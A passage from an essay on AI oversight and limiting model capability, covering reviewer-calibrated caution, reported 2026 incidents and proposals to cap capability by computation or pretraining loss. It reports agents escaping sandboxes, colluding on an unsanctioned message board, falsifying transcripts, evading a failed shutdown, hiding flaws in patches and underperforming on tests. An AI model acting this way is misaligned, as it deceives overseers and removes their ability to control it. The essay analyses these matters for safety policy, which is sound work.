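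In the experiments, the players learned to cooperate. An agent that had learned to cross a grid then faced patches of lava that were absent in training. Its overseer could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, so it replaced dangerous moves with random safe ones. Violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the players intervened on 28.2% of steps.

A second experiment used 144 scenarios about everyday tools, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones. But the "human" was another language model and the scenarios had fixed risks, so the results don't show how a tired reviewer would behave.

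The guarantee also weakens when the players' interests differ. If each player's reward can differ from a common reward by up to κ per step, the person can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent stops asking, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 that is 400κ, so small differences matter on long tasks. The person can intervene only if the agent asks, so the game describes a cooperative agent. A company that isn't sure its agent is cooperative needs permissions that the agent can't bypass by staying silent.

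### Adjusting how cautious the agent is

An older approach, called conservative agency, penalises an agent for having large effects. In one version, attainable utility preservation, the penalty depends on how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals. Deleting a database would reduce that ability and getting an administrator's password would increase it, so the penalty applies to both. The right weight for the penalty is hard to choose, because the agent does harm if the weight is too low and does nothing if it is too high.

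Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, set the weight automatically. They start from a safe baseline action and ask several weaker reviewers to score every option. The penalty for an option is

the sum over reviewers of |score for the option − score for the baseline|,

and the system picks the option with the highest value of

the agent's own score − λ × penalty.

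The table gives an invented example with three patches for the same bug.

| Patch | Agent's score | Penalty | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 0.3 | Total at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal (baseline) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Moderate | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Thorough | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.45 | −0.60 |

As λ rises, the choice moves from the thorough patch to the moderate one and then to the minimal one. After each decision, the system updates the weight:

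new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α).

Here the loss is 1 if the chosen patch was harmful and 0 if it wasn't, α is the rate of harm that the company will accept, and η scales each adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a harmful patch raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless patches to cancel one harmful patch, so λ shows no net change when one patch in twenty is harmful.

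Let M be the weight at which the system always chooses the baseline. If λ starts at zero, the average loss over n decisions is at most

α + (M/η + 1)/n.

With a 5% target and M = 3, the bound is about 8.7% after 300 decisions and gets closer to 5% with more decisions. It holds even if an adversary chooses the tasks. But it requires a baseline that never does harm and reviewers who score every other option at least slightly differently from the baseline. If a patch has a hidden flaw that doesn't change any reviewer's score, no weight will rule the patch out.

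Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each, using different amounts of effort. Half the time, they told Sonnet to hide a security flaw in its most thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch after seeing only four random files from the project.

For comparison, the last column below gives the share of issues a company would solve if it ignored the reviewers and chose at random between the minimal and thorough patches, in the proportion that produced the same share of flawed patches. These figures are calculated from their results.

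| Setting | Flawed patches chosen | Issues solved | Issues solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always minimal | 0.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to most of its targets, but the reviewers' judgement added little. At the 5% target, it solved only two or three more issues out of 300 than random choice. Its main advantage is that it adapts. When the share of sabotaged attempts jumped from 20% to 80% partway through, the rate of flawed patches stayed within about two percentage points of the target, while a method based on majority votes went well over it. The table also supports Gwern's argument, since the same model solved more than twice as many issues when it could take more turns with its tools.

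The method did better in a text adventure game with labels for unethical choices. With a 15% target, violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. With a 5% target, they fell to 6.2%, but average reward dropped from 54.0 to 39.5.

The company would also have to find out which approved patches were harmful, and it may not discover a well-hidden back door for months. Overman and Bayati note that the method controls a long-run average and isn't well suited to rare catastrophes. One bad patch in twenty may be tolerable if the faults are minor, but not if they are back doors.

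### Isolation that failed in 2026

All these methods depend on the company's restrictions working. In the July 2026 test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the others. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack.

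Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had tasks that mistakes in the test had made impossible. Later arrivals joined in quickly. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part, although agents recognised in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task. Some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group. Together, the agents achieved things that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. A company that tests one agent alone could therefore underestimate what many can do together.

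METR also found that the agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The falsifications it saw were small tests, but a reviewer who relies on an agent's logs has to keep the agent from altering them. The investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*), so it shows that the isolation failed but not how strong it had been.

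An internal OpenAI model worked in a sandbox that was supposed to block internet access. Researchers had told it to share its results only inside the company, but the project's public instructions asked for submissions online. According to Wallstreetcn, the model spent about an hour looking for a way out, found one and published the results. OpenAI said earlier models would have stopped and gone back to the user. It concluded that approving actions one at a time can't control a whole run, because each step may look acceptable on its own.

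Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the July attack were insufficient. On 20 September, an agent in a restricted training environment reached an outside chatbot service. The newspaper Beijing Business Today (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that staff received it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI had planned to halt a process unless staff could confirm within 30 minutes that an alert was false.

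Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise a problem and the power to act on it. In September, OpenAI's staff knew about the problem, but their means of stopping it failed. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and later said this came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

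In October, OpenAI cut off internet access for frontier training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). It also had its strongest models attack the new boundaries. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI resumed training with stronger defences. By November, it could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026).

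Beijing Business Today reports that Anthropic also had failures, disclosing three escapes after reviewing more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs. They happened because an outside partner had set up the isolation incorrectly. The rate is about one in 47,000 runs, but two affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, so an escape can easily go uncounted.

### Can outer limits replace a cap on ability?

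Limits on tools, access and autonomy often hold against a weak agent. If the agent gives up when it is blocked, the company doesn't have to worry much about what it could do with more access. Relying on these limits is less safe with more capable and persistent agents, which search longer and find gaps that the engineers missed. But the company can use its own strongest models to look for gaps first, repair what they find and disconnect whatever the agent doesn't need. Securing a disconnected machine is also a more clearly defined job than teaching a reviewer to understand every patch.

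Training an agent not to escape can't reliably replace isolation either. The September training run already penalised that kind of escape, according to Beijing Business Today, and OpenAI decided not to restart the run.

Even perfect isolation doesn't make an agent's work safe to use. A company runs a coding agent to use its patches, and an approved patch leaves the sandbox and runs on live systems with the company's own permissions. If the patch contains a back door that the reviewer can't detect, isolation has only delayed the harm. Customers will also want more capable agents to have more access, so limits on tools, access and autonomy are likely to be weakest where agents do the most work.

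Outer limits therefore become harder to maintain and cover less of the risk as agents become more capable. They can still prevent direct harm and give the reviewer time, but they can't replace a limit on the agent's ability when the reviewer no longer understands what it is approving. The company might use a very capable agent for patches it can test thoroughly and undo within minutes, and a less capable one for changes that could do permanent damage.

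## Can one number define a limit for every developer?

A company can judge for itself which of its agents need a cap, but developers who want to stop at the same point need a quantity that all of them can measure and outsiders can check. They could count the computation that goes into a model, measure its pretraining loss, or test the finished model.

### Limits on computation

Developers count training computation in arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions. In Chapter 8 of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that computation is the easiest part of AI development to control, because AI chips are scarce and very hard to make, and auditors can count the operations they perform. Software, by contrast, crosses borders and costs almost nothing to copy. Aguirre would prohibit training a model with more than 10²⁷ operations or running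 one at more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The chips could meter their use and stop when a licence ran out.

Researchers at MIRI set far lower limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their draft prohibits training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or giving an existing model more than 10²³ operations of further training. Authorities would monitor smaller runs of 10²² operations or more, and owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 16 would need about two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴.

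Aguirre's limit on running a model is too high to help a reviewer much. Producing a token takes roughly two operations for each parameter the model uses. A coding agent that uses 10¹² parameters needs about 2 × 10¹² operations per token, so a system at the limit could produce 50 million tokens per second, enough for a million copies each writing 50 per second. Aguirre also mentions capping the speed of a single model, which might help reviewers more.

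A fixed limit on training computation gets weaker every year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated this gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, after t years a limit of C operations allows a model that would now take

C × 6^t

operations. After two years, a limit of 10²⁶ would allow what now takes 3.6 × 10²⁷. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ would need a little over two and a half years to allow what now takes 10²⁶. To keep the permitted level of ability constant, regulators would have to divide the limit by six every year.

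AI systems that help with research could raise the rate, while a strict limit could lower it, because researchers need computation to try out new methods. MIRI's draft also prohibits some research into better algorithms.

A computation limit can fail to restrict even models that advance the frontier. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders had estimated much more. The limit Aguirre proposed in early 2025 would have allowed these models more than ten times the computation they used.

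Regulators would also have to decide which operations count. For example, a developer might use one model to write training text for another and leave that computation out of the total.

### What pretraining loss measures

A limit on pretraining loss would not weaken in the same way, because it applies to what training achieves, no matter how little computation that takes. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks loss is a much better basis for a limit than computation alone, since efficiency gains seem to account for much of the recent acceleration.

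To measure the loss, a developer gives the model text that it didn't see in training. Suppose the text has N tokens, and the model gives the first token that actually occurs a probability of p₁, the second p₂, and so on. Then

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

and, with natural logarithms,

perplexity = e^loss.

The loss is therefore the logarithm of the perplexity. If the model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time.

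On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models and argued that every developer should use this measure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for developers to slow down together, but KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out that his proposal did not settle how to measure their pace.

The table gives Pachocki's main figures, which OpenAI measured on its own internal code. The perplexities are calculated from them, assuming natural logarithms.

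| Model | Log perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful chains of thought |
| A more recent model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | New results on open mathematical problems |
| Models he expects next | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Further transformative abilities, which he can't predict |

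These small differences add up because they apply to every token. The difference between 0.91 and 0.76 is 0.15 per token, or 150 over a program of 1,000 tokens. The better model therefore assigns the actual program a probability about 10⁶⁵ times as high as the other model does.

### Stopping until supervision catches up

Pachocki prefers loss to tests of particular tasks because models soon get nearly everything right on those tests, and the tests then no longer show progress. Loss has remained the same measure for years, and new abilities have reliably followed when it fell. KIberblick recounts his main example, in which solutions to long-open mathematical problems began appearing one after another in a single Slack thread soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and he doubts that work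 on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

He therefore proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as having a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. The next limit would then apply. He also wants developers to agree on ways to test models and check one another's safety claims. He doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

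Loss is practical to use as a limit because it falls gradually during pretraining, so a developer can watch it and stop in time. A test of the finished model can reveal a breach only after it has happened. Developers can also use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, which Kaplan gives as an example of its value in research.

How much a pause would hold developers back depends on how fast the loss would otherwise fall. If researchers needed a year to build a better monitor, a limit at 0.76 would have slowed OpenAI very little at the pace that Cotra and Denain estimated for the years up to early 2026. At the newer pace, it would keep the loss from falling by about 0.16, slightly more than the difference between GPT-4 and the model that produced the new mathematics.

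Pachocki himself acknowledges four weaknesses:

- Developers measure loss on different data, so their figures are hard to compare.
- A loss figure doesn't show which tasks a model can do.
- It leaves out improvements made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low it can go.

The limits are hard to space because the lowest possible loss is unknown. No model can predict every token, since some of what people write is arbitrary, such as the name a programmer picks for a variable. If the lowest possible loss is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable loss. If it is 0.66, the same step would remove four-fifths. Equally spaced limits might therefore allow very different amounts of progress.

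KIberblick also mentions a Google DeepMind preprint from January showing that a model with lower perplexity isn't necessarily better. This is a problem when ranking two similar models, but a limit only has to separate models that are far apart in capability.

### A margin over people

Eight days after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a similar proposal in broader terms in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They suggest that developers agree on limits to how capable a superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

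This is a relative cap, at least as written. Altman and Brockman say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They support using perplexity to measure progress, and call it their "closest approximation of model IQ".

Perplexity can't show how far a model is ahead of people. A senior engineer may be an excellent reviewer but bad at guessing the next token of a program, so the engineer's own loss would be a poor measure of the work they can judge. To turn the allowed margin between model and reviewer into a loss limit, somebody would have to test reviewers on the output of models with different losses and find the point where the reviewers begin to fail.

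The proposal also leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check that developers keep to it, and what would happen if one didn't, as Constantin notes. Altman and Brockman want society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed people. In Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*|

In a short commentary on the post, the education writer Stephen Downes dismisses the principle as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, since a threshold that depends on monitoring could stop a developer. But the principle can't stop anyone until somebody sets the first threshold.

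### Similar loss, different ability

On 4 December, Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but gave three reasons why loss alone is a poor basis for a limit.

First, loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. Faisal reports these figures:

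| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan infers that a model's loss indicates roughly the least it can do, but not the most, and the figures support this. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

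They don't make loss irrelevant, though. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, and neither was a reasoning model like o1 or o3. So lower loss may well bring more ability when later training is similar, as Pachocki's argument requires, but one pair of models is weak evidence. Anthropic calculated the scores itself, even for its competitor's models, so a shared limit would need scores from someone else.

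Lower loss also improves the reasoning a model does without writing it down. A limit on loss might therefore restrain the kind of progress that is hardest for a supervisor to follow, even though it misses a large part of total progress.

### Making a model look worse

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can manipulate the loss. A developer under a loss limit wants a worse loss, which is easier to arrange than a better one. According to Ifeng Technology (2026), Kaplan argues that a developer could change how it trains a model to worsen the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost.

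Suppose the limit is 0.75 and a company's model has a loss of 0.72. The company could alter the network so that 3% of the probability always goes to a nonsense token, and have its software ignore that token when the model is in use. Each correct token would then get 97% of its former probability, so the loss would rise by −log 0.97, or about 0.03. That would bring the model just within the limit, even though its patches would be as good as before.

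*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a more extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to any text containing a Z. It could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick at once, and would probably find the nonsense token too.

Other cases are harder to judge. A company might use legitimate methods that could also change the loss, such as training its model to predict several tokens at a time or to fill in gaps. It might add training data that worsens the loss and make that effect hard to undo. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would need to read the training code, inspect the data and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden ability. They expect auditors to catch the worst cases, and developers could then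 amend the standard.

Tests of finished models have the same weakness. A model can do badly on a test and still have the ability, as the password-locked models did. A developer could also get a low score by giving the model poor tools or little time to think. Commercial pressure limits this for released products, because customers soon discover what a model can do, but not for models that a developer keeps to itself.

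Those internal models may be the most important to measure. Jiqizhixin (2026), a Chinese technology site, reports that Anthropic's curve includes three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest publicly available Claude model. A limit that applied only to released models would not cover it.

### Pushing developers towards reinforcement learning

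Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Developers might pretrain smaller models and train them much harder afterwards.

Ifeng Technology reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Each environment is a task with its own scoring, so each one can allow reward hacking. Checking thousands of them is a large job for any supervisor, and a company that relies more on reinforcement learning will probably need more environments.

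In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also warns that developers could use a pause to find better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, meaning progress that a developer has made but not yet used. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year through a two-year pause, a developer that then dropped the limit could immediately train a model as if it had 36 times as much computation. Someone might also steal or leak the unused methods during the pause.

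Larsen and colleagues still think a loss limit would be better than none. They argue that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained earlier, and that developers might lift the limit gradually or never. They would prefer to restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well. They also note that other ways of slowing down create overhangs. For example, a company that moves its chips from capability research to safety research can later move them back.

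They also take Kaplan's first objection seriously. They find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any person. That system could then probably build more capable successors despite a limit on loss, so a lasting slowdown would also need other limits.

It is less clear than Kaplan's objection suggests whether the shift towards reinforcement learning would help or hurt a supervisor. OpenAI found in its experiments that smaller models that reason at length can match larger ones and are easier to monitor. But the versions of o3 with more reinforcement learning sided more with their grader. A developer could compare two models with the same capability score, one with a lower loss and the other with more reinforcement learning, to see in which model the reviewer misses faults more often. No such comparison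 seems to be public.

### Different tokenizers and different text

Developers use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that a model's score depends on its tokenizer, its vocabulary size and the test text, so equally capable models can get very different scores.

A fairly simple way to fix the tokenizer problem is to divide a model's total loss by the number of characters instead of the number of tokens. Suppose two models predict a 4,000-character file equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one tokenizer cuts the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, the first model's loss is 0.90 per token and the second's is 1.00, but both have a loss of 0.225 per character.

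The choice of text is a harder problem. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, which other developers can't see, and a model's loss on code may be a poor guide to its abilities in biology or persuasion. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could quite easily assemble a shared set of texts for testing every developer's models. The third party would have to keep the texts secret and replace them regularly, because a model trained on them would get a misleadingly low loss. The set should also exclude AI-written text, since a model might find text from similar models unusually easy to predict.

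Defenders of loss usually argue that it can be useful without being comparable between developers. Don't Worry About the Vase argues that changes in loss within one family of models matter most at first. Kaplan likewise treats the slopes of the two companies' curves as comparable, but not their heights. If a developer keeps its test and tokenizer the same, both it and an auditor can see whether its progress is speeding up.

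Even one developer's trend can mislead. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and according to the blog, the published losses may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the test code into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 1.01 per token instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's loss of about 0.90 would then be a considerable improvement, even though it is close to GPT-4's.

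Trends could help an outsider notice that one developer is speeding up, but a common limit on ability would need a shared test. Suppose every developer agreed not to go more than 0.03 below its best loss on a certain date. The developer with the best model would keep its lead, and the others would have to stop at a lower level of ability. A fall of 0.03 might also reflect a larger gain in ability on one developer's test than on another's.

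O'Shei would rather test whether a model completes tasks, stays within its permissions and behaves safely in an isolated environment. Such tests measure more directly what a supervisor wants to know, but models improve so quickly that the tests need constant replacement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. KIberblick cites METR's estimate that the length of task an agent can complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

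### Several measures instead of one

Kaplan proposes tracking a model's general ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal describes these measures as a replacement for a loss limit, while Ifeng Technology describes them as additions. Ifeng Technology's reading fits better with Kaplan's statement that a complete system would need to make up for the drawbacks of loss. Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies, where they could check models that the public can't use.

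Amodei has proposed that a developer that trains a model beyond the current frontier should wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. The capability score would help identify which models the rule covers, and the measure of research speed would help show whether the wait was working.

Each measure misses something, and a developer or a model could make each of them look lower than it should.

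| Measure | What it can miss | How it could come out too low |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Better algorithms | The developer leaves some computation out of the total |
| Pretraining loss | Gains from later training | The developer makes the predictions slightly worse |
| General capability score | Unusual strength in one skill | The developer tests with poor tools, or the model underperforms |
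| Ability to evade monitors | Methods the testers didn't think of | The model hides its ability during the test |
| Speed-up of AI research | Dangers outside research | The developer gives people credit for work that AI did |

A developer that has to stay under all these limits can't evade them by manipulating just one measure. Limiting the final capability score would also remove the incentive to shift effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning. But each added measure creates another chance of a false alarm and another definition for rivals to dispute.

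The speed-up of AI research is probably the measure least ready to serve as a limit. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, suggested tracking how much research and development AI does, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computation. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how difficult this is even with unusual access. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very unsure about it. The public version also lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed, saying it could help competitors.

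A model's ability to evade monitors is the closest measure of the capability gap between it and its supervisor, because it depends on both. A single limit on the reviewer's error rate would account for differences between developers' reviewers, which a single limit on loss or computation would not.

An outside auditor could, for instance, require every company's reviewer to catch at least 99% of the working flaws in a secret set of patches. A company that failed could improve its reviewer or use a weaker agent. For the auditor to be 95% confident that a reviewer meets that standard, the reviewer would have to catch about 300 flaws without missing any. Some of these flaws should have arisen in ordinary training rather than been planted.

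The auditor can run this test only on a model that already exists, so the test gives little warning before a new one is ready. To get earlier warning, developers could agree to pause whenever a model in pretraining reaches a certain loss, and to continue only if their reviewers pass the test on the best model they have so far. This resembles Pachocki's plan, with the reviewer's error rate as the milestone. These pauses would still allow a large jump in ability through reinforcement learning, so developers would have to repeat the test during that stage too.

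## What does a cap cost, and would developers keep to it?

When a company's reviewer fails an auditor's test, the company has to improve the reviewer or run a weaker agent. A weaker agent is less useful, and even a developer that agrees with the reasons for a cap may drop it if a rival gets ahead.

### Four kinds of cost

Researchers have measured lost performance better than any other drawback of capping, and the loss varies widely with the kind of cap. Filtering out text on biological threats did not hurt the performance of O'Brien and colleagues' models on unrelated subjects. Restricting Overman and Bayati's agent to minimal patches more than halved the number of software issues it solved. Training for legibility reduced accuracy in mathematics somewhat, and MONA agents earned less reward, though in the published tests the reward they missed came from cheating.

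A cap on general ability holds back every kind of work. Figures in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* suggest how large the loss could be. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks Anthropic's staff gave it rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. A company still using the models from six months earlier would have succeeded on only about 26% of such tasks. The comparison is rough, because another copy of Claude judged the results and the tasks may have changed over time. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the real effect was somewhat smaller.

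The claim that a cap would do harm by delaying benefits rests almost entirely on argument. OpenAI points to scientific discovery, treatments for disease and defence against cyberattacks, but nobody seems to have measured how much of this a cap would postpone. A benefit may be delayed by less than the length of the pause. Suppose, for illustration, that a future AI system will find a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year. If a six-week pause in training delays the treatment by six weeks, about 11,500 people die who would have lived. If other research continues during the pause and the treatment arrives only three days late, the figure is about 800.

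Some benefits do not depend on stronger models. Anthropic expects major changes even if AI abilities stayed at today's level, because people have barely begun to use what exists. Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious security flaws in its first weeks of searching important software, and repairing them is now slower than finding them.

A cap can also slow the research that would let a developer lift it. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computation. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and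 people had chosen the problem and the scoring rules.

The models that did this work already existed in April, so a cap at their level would have kept their help. A cap takes away the extra help that stronger models might give, and no experiment has measured how much that would be. A developer can also reduce the loss by restricting what a strong model works on. For example, if it bars a new model from capability research for two months, it can still use the model for safety work during that time.

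No developer has published a figure for ground lost to rivals. OpenAI said only that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

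A developer that caps its model may lose less ground to Chinese companies than to domestic rivals. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. How much this helps depends on how much Chinese companies still learn from American ones in these ways. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI have already made it much harder to train a model on their models' outputs.

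### Why dropping the cap pays

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to keep a cap. Each cell below shows illustrative payoffs, A's first and B's second, where higher is better.

| | B keeps the cap | B drops the cap |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the cap | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| A drops the cap | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

A gains 2 points by dropping the cap if B keeps it, and 3 points if B drops it too. The same holds for B, so both drop the cap and get 3 points each, although both would prefer the 6 they would each get if both kept it.

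A penalty can change this only if somebody is likely to detect a violation. Suppose the penalty for breaking the cap is worth 5 points.

| Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Best choice for each developer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5 | Drop the cap, whatever the other does |
| 50% | 2.5 | Do the same as the other |
| 80% | 4.0 | Keep the cap, whatever the other does |

At 50% detection, two developers will both keep the cap if they trust each other to, and otherwise both will drop it. Either way, neither has a reason to change alone. Better inspection can therefore be as effective as a heavier penalty. At 30% detection, the penalty would have to exceed 10 points for keeping the cap to be the best choice in every case.

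The threat of retaliation can also keep developers to an agreement without a regulator. Suppose the developers choose again every month, and each month counts for 90% as much as the one before. A developer that secretly drops the cap gains 2 points a month until the other notices and drops it too, after which both are 3 points a month worse off than if they had kept to the agreement. Cheating then leaves the developer worse off overall if the other responds within eight months. If each month counts for only 70% as much as the last, the response has to come within two. A developer that expected an early lead to become permanent would care even less about retaliation, because its rival might never be able to retaliate.

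Fear of the technology changes the payoffs too. If A thinks an uncapped model might escape its control, the 8 points for racing ahead alone might fall to 5, and A would keep the cap as long as B did. But if B dropped the cap, A might drop it too, since A would face much of the danger either way.

RogerDearnaley makes a similar argument in defence of Anthropic. If a company thinks things will go well 80% of the time if it develops the technology and perhaps 60% of the time if somebody else does, stopping alone looks unwise. The argument treats both percentages as fixed. If the company has an even chance of getting there first, racing gives a 70% chance that things go well, compared with 60% if it stops. But if the race makes both developers hurry and lowers both percentages by 15 points, the chance from racing falls to 55%, and stopping is the better choice. The argument therefore depends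 on how much the company speeds up its rivals by racing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a way to reward safety without using penalties, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies take more interest in the practice after a few recruits have done so. In the table, if better recruits and loyal customers were worth 4 points to any developer with a cap, each developer would do better by keeping its cap, whatever the other did. But Amodei's evidence comes from Anthropic's own recruiting, and most practices that attract recruits probably involve a far smaller sacrifice than holding back a model. He also concedes that this approach works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

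### Restraint and its difficulties

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject for himself, points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that safety research takes time. If developers don't have enough time at each stage to make the next one safe, they will fail, even if AI systems do most of the research. He thinks opponents of restraint often avoid this point. They can deny that human survival depends on restraint in any realistic scenario, but if they accept that it does in some, their plan in those scenarios is "to die". At a minimum, he wants people to develop the ability to slow down in case the evidence of danger gets stronger.

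One of Carlsmith's doubts about how this would work in practice is that governments can control the supply of AI chips but would find it much harder to monitor research into better algorithms. Each improvement in algorithms lets any chips outside their control do more. If an agreement missed 1% of the world's AI chips and algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, then after about two and a half years, whoever held those chips and had the latest algorithms could do what had taken all of the world's chips at the start.

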